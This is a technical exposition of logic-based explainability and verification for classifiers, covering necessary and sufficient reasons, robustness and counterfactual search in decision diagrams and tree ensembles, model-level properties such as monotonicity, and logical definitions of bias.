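In August 2026, Liem and Dubslaff published a method that filters the whole set of prime implicants without listing them. It stores the set as a decision diagram with two extra variables per feature, one for whether the feature appears in a term and one for whether it is negated. An older recursion by Coudert and Madre builds the diagram. The prime implicants that do not mention X are those of (Δ | X) ∧ (Δ | ¬X). Adding X to each prime implicant of Δ | X that is not already among these gives the ones that contain X, and the ones that contain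 ¬X are found similarly. The filters then traverse this diagram and the constraint's diagram together, removing unwanted terms. One filter keeps terms that match at least one input of interest, another keeps terms that match all of them, and a third keeps terms that match only inputs of interest.

Liem and Dubslaff's example is an email program with six options, of which only 8 of the 64 combinations are valid. Encryption requires exactly one of the Caesar, AES and RSA methods, and messages encrypted with AES or RSA take a long time to decipher. Filtering starts with five prime implicants, including one that turns off the compulsory email function. The first filter leaves three: AES, RSA, and encryption without Caesar. A further step keeps only encryption without Caesar, because it covers every valid combination that the other two cover. Liem and Dubslaff prove that the three filters are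 correct and provide a C++ implementation, but they leave experiments to future work and have not yet measured how much time the method saves.

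## What would change the decision: necessary reasons and shortest paths

A rejected loan applicant may care more about what would have changed the bank's decision than about why it declined. The neuron's decision on A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 survives any single change, because the other two inputs are enough to sustain it, but any two changes reverse it. The prime implicants of the complete reason for a decision are the sufficient reasons, and its prime implicates show what it would take to change the decision.

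### Necessary reasons

A clause is an implicate of a formula if the formula entails it. It is a prime implicate if the formula no longer entails it once any literal is dropped. Darwiche defines the necessary reasons for a decision as the prime implicates of its complete reason. For the neuron, the complete reason is (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C), and these three clauses are the necessary reasons. To violate one of them, we change every feature it mentions:

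| Necessary reason | Change that violates it | New weighted sum | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ∨ B | A and B off | 0.00 | 0 |
| A ∨ ¬C | A off, C on | −0.10 | 0 |
| B ∨ ¬C | B off, C on | 0.10 | 0 |

With binary features, the only way to violate a necessary reason is to change every feature in it. This always flips the decision, but changing only some of those features never does.

Necessary reasons for the same decision can differ in length. The decision to admit Greg, the college applicant, has two necessary reasons. One is that he passed the exam, so failing it would have been enough to keep him out. The other is that he had either applied before or had work experience. This reason has two literals, and both would have had to be false to reverse the decision this way.

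*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defined the same notion under the name "contrastive explanation". A greedy algorithm finds one by starting with all features free to change and going through them in turn. It fixes each feature at its current value if the features still free can flip the decision. On the neuron, the algorithm can fix A because B and C together can flip the decision. It must then leave B and C free because neither can flip it alone. As with sufficient reasons, a DNNF for the opposite class is enough for these tests.

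### Hitting sets

Sufficient and necessary reasons determine each other. A set of feature values guarantees the decision exactly when it includes a feature from every set of features that could be changed to flip the decision. If it missed one of those sets, we could flip the decision by changing the features in that set while keeping the chosen values. Conversely, if the chosen values do not guarantee the decision, some instance shares them but has the opposite outcome. The features on which that instance differs from the original are a set that could be changed to flip the decision, and it includes none of the chosen features.

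The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons, and vice versa. For the neuron, both collections consist of the pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. No feature belongs to all three pairs, but any two features include at least one from each pair.

A decision's sufficient reasons usually differ from its necessary reasons. For example, the pregnancy classifier S ∨ (B ∧ U) puts a patient in the "no" class if her blood test (B) is positive but her urine test (U) and scan (S) are negative. The only sufficient reason for this decision is that the urine test and scan are both negative. The necessary reasons are the minimal sets that contain at least one of these two results, {U} and {S}, so changing either result alone would flip the decision.

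Ignatiev and colleagues derived this duality from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty devices. In that theory, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given how the device behaves. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if faulty, would account for the behaviour. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. To apply this to a classifier, we treat each feature value as a component that works if the value is kept, and suppose that we have observed the opposite decision. The minimal conflicts are then the sufficient reasons, and the diagnoses are the necessary reasons.

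A solver can use the duality to find a smallest sufficient reason. It collects necessary reasons as it goes, picks a smallest set of features that hits all those found so far, and tests whether their values guarantee the decision. On the neuron, it might proceed as follows:

1. The empty set guarantees nothing, and the counterexample yields the necessary reason on {A, B}.
2. A hits that pair but does not guarantee the decision, and the counterexample yields {B, C}.
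3. B hits both pairs but also fails, which yields {A, C}.
4. No single feature hits all three pairs. The solver tries A and B together, which do guarantee the decision.

Since every smaller set misses a known necessary reason, no shorter sufficient reason exists.

The duality also means that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some necessary reason, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. The number of each can still differ greatly. For example, a complete reason made of ten separate either-or conditions has 1,024 sufficient reasons but only ten necessary ones. In a decision tree, each path to a leaf of another class disagrees with the instance on some set of features, and the necessary reasons are the minimal sets among these. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the necessary reasons can therefore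 be computed in polynomial time, while there may be exponentially many sufficient reasons.

### Robustness as a shortest path

The robustness of a decision is the length of its shortest necessary reason. On an OBDD, it can be found without computing any reasons. Each edge has length 0 if it agrees with the instance and 1 if it disagrees, and the robustness is the length of the shortest path from the root to the opposite output. Shi and colleagues credit Shih, Choi and Darwiche with showing in 2018 that this takes linear time.

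For the neuron's decision on A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the target is output 0. Working upward from the outputs, we get:

| Node | Tests | Cost if 0 | Cost if 1 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C | cannot reach output 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 + 1 (through node 4) | cannot reach output 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 (through node 4) | 1 |
| 1 | A | 1 + 1 (through node 2) | 0 + 2 (through node 3) | 2 |

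The robustness is 2. Three paths require exactly two changes (A and B, A and C, or B and C), so they match the three necessary reasons.

This works because no path in an OBDD tests a feature twice. Any path to output 0 therefore describes real instances, and we can leave the features it does not test unchanged. We can give larger weights to changes that are harder to make, and infinite weight to changes that nobody can make.

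A similar calculation works on any DNNF for the opposite class. A literal has value 0 if it agrees with the instance and 1 if it doesn't. An OR gate takes the smallest value among its branches, and an AND gate adds up the values of its branches, which share no variables.

The shortest flip is easy to find on an OBDD, but finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard. A flip needs only one path to the other outcome, while a sufficient reason must rule out every such path.

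The method fails on graphs that can test a feature twice. Suppose a graph tests A and outputs 1 if A is off. If A is on, the graph tests A again, outputting 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. No instance can reach output 0, so no change can flip the decision. Yet for A = 1 there is a path to output 0 with length 1, counting only the tests where the path disagrees with the instance. The path treats A as on at the first test and off at the second. Attaching a copy of a forest's second tree to each leaf of the first can easily create such paths.

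The weak test-once graphs that Ji and Darwiche build from random forests have no such impossible paths, but a shortest-path search can still count a change to one feature more than once. For a person aged 45, a path through "under 40" and then "under 30" disagrees with the instance twice, so the search counts two changes even though only age changes.

### Shortest flips in a random forest

Ji and Darwiche avoid both problems by computing robustness from the complete reason, which they obtain from a weak test-once graph in OR-decomposable form. For each gate, their algorithm computes the smallest number of features that must change to break it. A literal needs one change. An AND gate breaks when any of its branches breaks, so it needs only as many changes as the branch that needs the fewest. An OR gate breaks only when all its branches break, and since they share no variables, their numbers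 add up. In the neuron's complete reason, (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C), each clause needs two changes, so the AND also needs two. The algorithm takes linear time if it stores the result for each gate, and it also records which sets of features achieve the minimum.

The equivalent formula [A ∧ (B ∨ ¬C)] ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) shows why the circuit must be OR-decomposable. The same rules still give 2, but they find the flips that change A and B or A and C and miss the one that changes B and C, because they count the changes once for each branch.

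When features have more than two values, knowing which ones to change is not enough. Susan, the patient aged at least 55 who is overweight and has blood type A, has two necessary reasons for her "yes". One is her age, and the other is that she is overweight or has blood type A. There are six ways to violate the second while keeping her age the same, and only three of them flip the decision:

| | Blood type B | Blood type AB | Blood type O |
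|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | yes | yes | no |
| Normal weight | yes | no | no |

General necessary reasons solve this problem. They are the prime implicates of the general reason that remain after the same filtering as for general sufficient reasons. Besides her age, Susan has two:

- she is overweight, or her blood type is A, B or AB;
- she is overweight or underweight, or her blood type is A or B.

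Violating a general necessary reason always flips the decision. The first of the two reasons explains both "no" entries under blood type O, and the second explains both "no" entries in the normal-weight row.

To find all the shortest flips, Ji and Darwiche start from the feature sets recorded during the robustness calculation. They rewrite the general reason as an AND of clauses and keep only the clauses whose features fit one of these sets. Within each set, they combine clauses by resolution, which intersects the two clauses' allowed values for one feature and joins the rest with OR, and they delete redundant clauses. They can safely discard the clauses that fit no set because a combined clause mentions every feature of both originals, so those clauses can never produce one that fits. The violations of the remaining clauses are exactly the shortest flips.

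Ji and Darwiche tested these algorithms on their compiled forests. The times below are averages per decision and exclude compilation:

| Dataset | Trees | Average robustness | Necessary reasons | Seconds to list them | Shortest general necessary reasons | Seconds to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 100 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.0001 | 1.68 | 0.001 |
| ann-thyroid | 100 | 1.25 | 3.58 | 0.009 | 1.87 | 0.19 |
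| appendicitis | 100 | 1.88 | 8.69 | 0.004 | 19.75 | 1.9 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 1.41 | 44.96 | 0.33 | 7.59 | 3.7 |
| ring | 25 | 1.21 | 236.86 | 1.1 | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 1.73 | 777.89 | 2.9 | 7.69 | 0.16 |

On the ionosphere dataset, a typical decision has hundreds of necessary reasons, but about eight clauses describe all the shortest ways to flip it. Listing the necessary reasons was about 27 times faster than listing a similar number of sufficient reasons.

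Average robustness was below 2 on all 19 datasets, so changing one or two features is usually enough to flip a decision. Robustness measures only how many features must change, not by how much, so a decision with low robustness may still be hard to flip if, for example, the one change needed is doubling someone's income.

### Choosing the new decision

With more than two classes, a flip can produce a decision other than the one the applicant wants. Darwiche gives the example of a bank that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. An applicant who was offered a small loan and wants a large one has no use for a change that leads to a refusal. The remedy is to merge "small loan" and "decline" into one class and explain why the applicant is in it, so that any flip leads to a large loan.

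In a random forest, a change can produce a tied vote between the target class and another. The instance then still belongs to the merged class, so the method misses the change. Ji and Darwiche therefore negate the target's class formula instead of merging the other classes. This requires an extra compilation step, which took between 0.1 and 125 seconds per class on seven datasets.

A flip also describes only one new instance, and an applicant's other circumstances may change in the meantime. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends contrastive explanations to allow for such changes. For the patient with a positive blood test and two negative results, a positive urine test changes the decision to "yes" whatever the scan shows, provided the blood test stays positive. Its algorithm finds such conditions by looking for a sufficient reason for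 the new decision that includes all the changed features. One always exists, because a reason that left out a changed feature would still guarantee the new decision with that feature back at its old value, so the change would not have been minimal.

In their experiments, explanations that suggested changing only a few features required many others to stay the same. For boosted trees, which are ensembles that add up their trees' numerical scores instead of taking a vote, the explanations changed about two features on average and required about eight others to stay the same. For small neural networks, they also changed about two, but required about 21 others to stay the same.

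### Leaves, boxes and cliques

One can also search a tree ensemble for flips without compiling it. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns this search into a graph problem. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with an interval of allowed values for each feature. Each leaf is a vertex, and an edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A joint outcome of the ensemble consists of one leaf from each tree, and it is possible exactly when those leaves form a clique, meaning that an edge joins every two of them.

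Consider a forest of three trees that vote on loans:

- the first votes "yes" if the applicant is at least 40;
- the second votes "yes" if the applicant is under 30;
- the third votes "yes" if the applicant's income is at least 50,000.

There are eight ways to pick one leaf per tree, but two are impossible because nobody is both at least 40 and under 30. Of the six remaining cliques, two give a majority for "yes". Both require an income of at least 50,000, one with an age of at least 40 and the other with an age under 30. An applicant aged 35 who earns 40,000 must change both age and income to get the loan, so the robustness of the refusal is 2.

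Checking leaves in pairs is enough because each leaf's box is made of one interval per feature. If every two boxes overlap, so do every two of their intervals for any given feature. The largest lower end then lies below the smallest upper end, because those two ends belong either to the same interval or to two that overlap. Some value therefore lies in all the intervals, and choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that is in every box. Sets of other shapes can overlap two at a time without having a point in common, as the three sides of a triangle do.

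For a single tree, the problem is easy. In one pass through the tree, we can compute the distance from the instance to the box of each leaf with a different class and take the minimum. For an ensemble, the problem is NP-complete, a result that Chen and colleagues credit to Kantchelian and colleagues (2016). The forest built earlier from a CNF formula shows why it is hard, because an instance in the "no" class can be changed to reach "yes" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

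Chen and colleagues' bound on the running time is more informative. They measure distance by the largest change in any one feature. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes at most about $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$ steps, whichever is smaller. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if either K or d is fixed, but practical ensembles often have dozens of both trees and features.

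For larger ensembles, the method computes a guaranteed lower bound on robustness instead of the exact value. Suppose the applicant's age can move by six years and the income by 6,000. If we check each tree separately, the first two can each switch to "yes", which would make a majority. If we merge these two trees, which both test age, and list their compatible leaves, at most one of them can vote "yes". The third tree still votes "no", so the refusal is safe within these limits. Merging more trees gives tighter bounds but takes longer, and we can stop at any time with a valid bound.

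Another option is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) requires thresholds for the same feature in different trees to differ by more than twice the largest change an attacker is allowed to make. No input can then be within reach of two such thresholds, so an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree. The effects on individual trees therefore add up, and verification takes polynomial time. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees. The method restricts which ensembles one can train, and it does not help with an ensemble that already exists.

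### Exact searches in 2025 and 2026

Most exact tools for existing ensembles use a general-purpose solver for the search. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and finds that they grow exponentially with ensemble size. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of solver at finding a provably smallest change, using ten datasets. "Smallest" usually meant the least total movement across features, although some tests counted changed features instead. The paper's own method uses constraint programming. Each feature takes one of finitely many intervals, and the solver keeps eliminating intervals that cannot work. For forests of 100 trees of depth 5 that average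 their trees' class scores, this method's median time was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset. A mixed-integer program, which states the problem as linear constraints with some whole-number variables, took between 5.8 and 61.9 seconds.

When each tree instead cast a single vote, a MaxSAT solver was usually fastest. The solver must satisfy the clauses that describe the forest and the desired class. It may violate the clauses that keep features where they are, but it minimises the total weight of those it violates.

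The smallest change is not always realistic. According to a separate outlier detector, only 18% of the smallest changes led to plausible inputs on a dataset of wheat seeds, compared with 96% on census data. Requiring plausible inputs raised the constraint solver's median times to between 9 and 43 seconds.

Finding every closest flip can take far longer than finding one minimal flip. In Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 experiments on boosted trees, finding one contrastive explanation took 0.8 seconds on average and succeeded for all 3,755 decisions. Listing all the closest flips hit the five-minute limit on 428 of them. Among the decisions that finished, the median number of closest flips was 19, but one had 17,697.

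Exact search can also show whether a classifier withstood an attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) studies network intrusion detectors. A random forest still caught 99.8% of attacks after an adversary altered them within set limits. But the adversary's search tried only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it could have skipped over a threshold between them. An exact mixed-integer search, following Kantchelian and colleagues, confirmed that the forest was robust within those limits.

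For neural networks, *FocusBranch* (2026) checks whether changing a given number of pixels can alter the classification of an image. Most of its comparisons set this limit at three, four or six pixels. For some images, it proves that no change within the limit alters the classification, while a solver finds one that does with one more pixel. Together, these results give the image's exact robustness, which is the smallest number of pixel changes that alters its classification.

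A solver starts from scratch on every decision, so compilation can still be worthwhile when there are many decisions. For example, if a solver needed three seconds per decision on Ji and Darwiche's ann-thyroid forest, compiling the forest would save time after about 800 decisions in a class.

In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) instead convert a forest once into non-overlapping boxes, each with its class, and build a search index of the boxes in each class. The index groups nearby boxes inside larger ones. If a larger box is farther from the input than the closest change of class found so far, the search can skip everything in it and still guarantee an optimal answer.

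For forests of 100 trees of depth 5 on five datasets, queries took from a few to a few tens of milliseconds. As with circuits, the compiled form can grow exponentially in the worst case. Each user can set different penalties for changing different features, including one high enough to rule out changing features such as age, without rebuilding the index.

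## Questions about the whole model

Before using a loan classifier, a bank may want to know whether an applicant's postcode can ever affect the decision, or whether a higher income can ever lead to a refusal. These questions concern all possible applicants rather than a particular one. Audemard and colleagues reduce many such questions to basic operations from the knowledge compilation map, such as conditioning and equivalence, so the map also shows which compiled forms allow them to be answered in polynomial time.

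Their example is a random forest of three trees that sorts fruit by whether it is sweet, green and round. A tree can vote for several classes at once, and the forest puts a fruit in every class that gets at least two votes. The class formulas are:

- grapefruit: not sweet and not green;
- banana: not round;
- apple: round, and either sweet or green but not both.

The formulas show two oddities: a fruit with none of the three features is both a grapefruit and a banana, and a fruit with all three belongs to no class. In a larger forest, one can find the instances that belong to no class by conditioning the circuit on every class label being false and listing the satisfying inputs.

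### Features that a class requires, excludes or ignores

A feature is mandatory for a class if every instance in the class has it, and forbidden if none does. For example, roundness is mandatory for apples and forbidden for bananas. Given a class formula Δ, a feature X is mandatory if Δ | ¬X is unsatisfiable, and forbidden if Δ | X is unsatisfiable. The three-input neuron has no mandatory or forbidden inputs, since it can fire with any one of them on or off. Both tests need only conditioning and a satisfiability check, so they take time linear in the size of a DNNF.

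A feature is irrelevant to a class if changing it never moves an instance into or out of the class. This holds exactly when Δ | X and Δ | ¬X are equivalent. For the neuron, conditioning on A gives

f | A = B ∨ ¬C and f | ¬A = B ∧ ¬C.

These differ when B and C are both on, so A is relevant. By the same test, so are B and C.

An input's weight is a poor guide to its relevance. Suppose we give the neuron a fourth input, D, with weight 0.40, so that it fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C + 0.40D ≥ 0.52. Turning D on has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.52 to 0.12. The other inputs never sum to a value between 0.10 and 0.52, so this changes no decision and D is irrelevant. If D's weight were 0.45, it would determine whether the neuron fires when A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1.

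In a reduced OBDD, irrelevant features are easy to spot because no node tests them. For a d-DNNF, the randomised equivalence test can check whether a feature is irrelevant by comparing the function with the feature set to true and to false, since conditioning a d-DNNF gives another d-DNNF.

### Features that push one way

A classifier is monotone in a feature if turning the feature on never takes an instance out of the class, and anti-monotone if turning it off never does. A lender would expect approval to be monotone in income. Monotonicity in X means that Δ | ¬X entails Δ | X, and anti-monotonicity is the reverse entailment.

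Conditioning the neuron on A gives B ∨ ¬C when A is on and B ∧ ¬C when A is off. The second entails the first, so the neuron is monotone in A. Conditioning on C gives A ∧ B when C is on and A ∨ B when C is off. Here the first entails the second, so the neuron is anti-monotone in C. For a single neuron, the signs of the weights already show this, but there is no such shortcut for a network or a forest.

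Darwiche and Hirth describe an admissions classifier that fails both tests. Its features are passing the entrance exam (E), being a first-time applicant (F), good grades (G), work experience (W) and a rich hometown (R), and it admits applicants who satisfy

[E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W).

If an applicant passed the exam and has good grades, but has no work experience and does not come from a rich hometown, the classifier admits them only if they are applying for the first time. If an applicant passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, but has neither good grades nor work experience, the classifier admits them only if they have applied before. Being a first-time applicant can therefore help or hurt, depending on the applicant's other characteristics.

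If a feature has several ordered values, such as income bands, it is enough to check one entailment between each band and the next.

Entailment between general d-DNNFs is intractable unless P = NP, and it remains so when both formulas come from the same circuit, as they do in a monotonicity test. Given any d-DNNFs α and β and a new feature X, the circuit (X ∧ β) ∨ (¬X ∧ α) is also a d-DNNF, and it is monotone in X exactly when α entails β. A fast monotonicity test would therefore give a fast entailment test.

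### Comparing models, classes and prototypes

Two classifiers agree everywhere if their formulas for each class are equivalent. Two formulas f and g disagree on the inputs that satisfy (f ∧ ¬g) ∨ (¬f ∧ g). If f is the original neuron and g is the same neuron with its threshold lowered to 0.05, only ¬f ∧ g is satisfiable, so the lower threshold adds a positive decision and removes none. The same checks on a pruned loan classifier would show whether pruning had turned any approvals into refusals.

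For d-DNNFs, the randomised test can prove that two circuits differ without giving an instance on which they do. We can find one by fixing the features one at a time, each to a value for which the circuits still differ. Every feature has at least one such value, and repeating the test almost always identifies it.

Audemard and colleagues also measure how similar two classes of the same classifier are. The Jaccard index is the number of instances in both classes divided by the number in at least one. It is 1/5 for bananas and grapefruit, and 0 for apples and grapefruit. A second measure, a distance, is the smallest number of features that must change to turn a member of one class into a member of the other. It is 0 for bananas and grapefruit, because the two classes overlap, and 1 for apples and grapefruit. By both measures, the forest's grapefruit class is closer to bananas than to apples,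 which suggests that something has gone wrong.

We can compute the Jaccard index by counting alone. To compute the distance, we can traverse two OBDDs with the same variable order together, choosing a value for each feature in each diagram and adding 1 whenever the two values differ. The distance is the smallest total among the pairs of paths on which both diagrams output 1.

If a classifier puts every instance in exactly one of two classes, neither measure is informative. The classes share no instances, so the Jaccard index is 0. If neither class is empty, the distance is always 1, because when an instance of one class is changed into an instance of the other one feature at a time, some single change must switch the class. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) leaves both measures out of its study of two-class classifiers for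 much the same reason.

A user may also want to know how far members of a class can be from the one they consider typical. If the typical apple is sweet, round and not green, the farthest apple is round, green and not sweet, at a distance of 2 because two features differ. A large distance can be a sign of biased training data.

We can calculate this distance on a DNNF much as we calculated robustness, except that each OR gate takes the largest value among its satisfiable branches instead of the smallest. We must also add 1 for each feature that a branch omits, because the farthest instance can differ from the prototype on that feature. For example, the neuron's OBDD outputs 1 after A = 1 and B = 1 without testing C. If the prototype has C off, this path still includes an instance at distance 1.

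The table summarises the reductions. "Optimisation" means finding the satisfying inputs with the smallest total weight. The last column applies to encodings with auxiliary variables.

| Question | Reduction | Operations | Form that suffices | Must forget auxiliary variables? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is X mandatory? | Δ with X off is unsatisfiable | conditioning, satisfiability | DNNF | no |
| Is X forbidden? | Δ with X on is unsatisfiable | conditioning, satisfiability | DNNF | no |
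| Is X irrelevant? | Δ with X on is equivalent to Δ with X off | conditioning, equivalence | structured d-DNNF | yes |
| Is Δ monotone in X? | Δ with X off entails Δ with X on | conditioning, entailment | structured d-DNNF | yes |
| Do two classifiers agree? | their class formulas are equivalent | equivalence | structured d-DNNF | yes |
| What share of instances do two classes have in common? | ratio of two counts | conditioning, counting | d-DNNF | no |
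| How close are two classes? | closest pair of satisfying inputs | conditioning, conjunction, optimisation | structured d-DNNF | no |
| How far does a class stray from a prototype? | farthest satisfying input | conditioning, optimisation | DNNF | no |

### When the encoding has extra variables

An encoding of a forest or network often has auxiliary variables, such as one for each tree's vote. Suppose we encode the neuron with a variable Z1 that equals ¬C ∧ (A ∨ B) and a variable Z2 that equals C ∧ A ∧ B, and let the neuron fire when Z1 ∨ Z2 is true. To test whether it is anti-monotone in C, we compare the conditions for firing with C on and off:

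- with C on, A ∧ B ∧ ¬Z1 ∧ Z2;
- with C off, (A ∨ B) ∧ Z1 ∧ ¬Z2.

An entailment test between two formulas can wrongly fail when their auxiliary variables have opposite values. In one example, forgetting the auxiliary variables Z1 and Z2 leaves A ∧ B and A ∨ B, and the first entails the second. Irrelevance tests can go wrong in the same way, because a feature may affect which trees vote "yes" without ever affecting the result.

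Satisfiability and counting don't have this problem. Each instance determines the value of every auxiliary variable, so it corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment of the encoding or to none. In distance calculations, we can give the auxiliary variables zero weight.

Forgetting auxiliary variables can make a tractable question intractable, because the forms with fast entailment and equivalence tests, such as OBDDs, can grow exponentially in the process. A circuit over the features alone avoids this problem because it has no auxiliary variables.

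Audemard and colleagues point out an exception for decision-DNNFs. If the features determine the auxiliary variables, we can replace each decision gate on an auxiliary variable with a plain OR of its two branches. No instance is compatible with both values of the variable, so the OR gate is still deterministic. If the original circuit follows a vtree, the result is a structured d-DNNF, which supports both tests.

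The exception doesn't cover the selector variables used earlier to show that forgetting can greatly increase the size of an OBDD, because the other variables don't determine them. It also doesn't cover encodings that require implications in only one direction. For example, one could encode A ∨ B by requiring that Z1 implies A, that Z2 implies B, and that Z1 or Z2 is true. The instance A = B = 1 then allows three settings of Z1 and Z2, so even counting gives the wrong answer.

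### Checking Bayesian network classifiers

Testing monotonicity directly on a Bayesian network is very hard. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) defines two kinds of monotonicity and proves that deciding either is complete for coNP with a PP oracle. It also gives an approximate algorithm that is always right when it reports that a network is monotone and is more likely to give an answer the longer it runs.

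Shih, Choi and Darwiche instead compile the classifier first. Their *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) shows that the ordered decision diagrams they had used to explain decisions can also be used to verify a classifier's behaviour, with case studies from medical diagnosis and educational assessment. According to Audemard and colleagues, the paper shows that irrelevant features can be identified in polynomial time on an OBDD, and also considers monotonicity for two-class classifiers.

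In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) compile a network into a decision diagram with the 2019 algorithm of Shih and colleagues, then encode the diagram in CNF and pass it to a SAT solver. The solver looks for counterexamples to two kinds of property. The first is an if-then rule, such as "every applicant of this description is creditworthy". The second is that, for a given profile, the decision changes at most once as a chosen feature rises. To test the second, the solver uses three copies of the classifier and looks for three increasing values of the feature at which the decision goes from high to low to high, or from low to high to low.

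Compiling a network of 76 variables took 280 seconds and produced a diagram of 260 nodes. Queries then took 3.4 seconds on average. A network of 37 variables took 220 seconds to compile and 6.6 seconds per query.

In a simulated audit, Stepka and colleagues trained ten networks on credit data and checked them against 11 expert rules. Test accuracy was a poor guide to whether a network followed the rules. Accuracy ranged only from 68.1% to 72.4%, but five networks satisfied none of the rules while the others satisfied up to seven. Two networks had the same accuracy to two decimal places, yet one satisfied four rules and the other none.

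They also checked how assets affected the decision for applicants with a fixed profile that included high net worth, no debt and an excellent payment history. Three of the ten networks failed, including the one that satisfied the most rules. But the published pseudocode does not require the three copies to have the same values for features outside the profile, such as income and age. Unless the software adds this requirement, some of the failures could be due to those features instead of assets.

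Checking an if-then rule doesn't require a solver once the diagram exists. One can delete the edges that contradict the rule's conditions and see whether any path still leads to the unwanted output, which takes linear time. An advantage of the CNF encoding is that it can be part of a larger formula describing a system that contains the classifier.

### Bias as a logical property

Darwiche and Hirth define bias in terms of protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, which should not influence a decision. A decision is biased if changing only protected features can change it. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

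They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If a sufficient reason contains no protected feature, it guarantees the decision whatever values the protected features take, so the decision is unbiased. Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, the instance's unprotected values guarantee it, and the greedy algorithm can reduce them to a sufficient reason without protected features.

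They also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Suppose a reason contains the protected feature X. The other values in the reason don't guarantee the decision on their own, so some instance has those values but gets the opposite decision. Changing X in that instance completes the reason and flips the decision, so the decision depends on X. A classifier is therefore biased exactly when at least one protected feature is relevant, which the irrelevance test can check.

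Suppose that coming from a rich hometown (R) is the only protected feature in the admissions classifier. Scott, Robin and April all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience, and the classifier admits all three.

| Applicant | First-time applicant | Rich hometown | Sufficient reasons | Is the decision biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | E∧G∧R, E∧W∧R, E∧¬F∧R, G∧W∧R | yes |
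| Robin | yes | yes | E∧F∧G, E∧F∧W, E∧G∧R, E∧W∧R, G∧W∧R | no |
| April | yes | no | E∧F∧G, E∧F∧W | no |

Scott would be rejected without the rich hometown (R). Robin would still be admitted, but three of the reasons for admitting Robin contain R, which proves that the classifier is biased. April's reasons don't reveal this bias, so the reasons for one decision can prove that a classifier is biased but not that it is unbiased.

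One can test a decision for bias without listing its reasons by conditioning the class formula on the instance's unprotected values. The decision is unbiased if the resulting formula is valid, meaning true for all values of the protected features. The formula reduces to R for Scott, so that decision is biased, and to "true" for Robin and April, so theirs are not. The test takes linear time if the complete reason is available.

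When a classifier uses several protected features, changing them one at a time can miss a biased decision. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants who have good grades and also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades and failed the exam, but he is male and comes from a rich hometown. He is still admitted if only one of these two protected features is changed, but rejected if both are.

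The definition can also miss discrimination that works through an unprotected feature. Suppose a lender treats ethnicity as protected but not postcode, and its classifier approves exactly those applicants who live in a certain district. If 90% of one ethnic group and 10% of another live there, the approval rates are 90% and 10%. Yet the only sufficient reason for each decision is where the applicant lives, so the definition counts neither the decisions nor the classifier as biased. Darwiche and Hirth mention zip code as a possible protected feature. If the lender protected postcode, every decision would count as biased, but someone would first have to recognise that postcode is standing in for ethnicity.

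A feasibility constraint can reveal a perfect proxy. If everyone in one group lives in the district and nobody in the other does, ethnicity alone guarantees the decision on every feasible input, which makes it a sufficient reason. But no feasible change to ethnicity alone can flip the decision, so the theorems linking reasons to bias no longer hold. With the 90% and 10% split, no such constraint applies, and only comparing the groups' approval rates reveals the disparity.

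## Counting questions: probabilities, average robustness and Shapley values

Computing an approval rate requires counting. If every instance is equally likely, the share of instances in a class is the number that satisfy its class formula divided by $2^n$. For the three-input neuron, that is 4 out of 8.

We can also find how common a feature is within a class by conditioning the circuit on the feature, counting again and dividing by the count for the whole class. Among the four instances on which the neuron fires, A is on in three, B in three and C in one. Shi and colleagues did this for every pixel of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The computation takes time linear in the size of the SDD. Among the images the network classifies as ones, the pixels in the middle are somewhat more likely to be white. Nearly all of those images are noise, so the frequencies describe the network's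 rule and not the way people write.

### Weighted counts

Few real features are on exactly half the time. If the features are independent, the only change to the gate-by-gate count is to give each literal its probability instead of 1. Suppose A is on with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.2. The half of the neuron's circuit with C off contributes 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.76, and the half with C on contributes 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the neuron fires with probability 0.76 + 0.09 = 0.85. Smoothing is unnecessary here because the probabilities of any omitted feature's two literals add up to 1.

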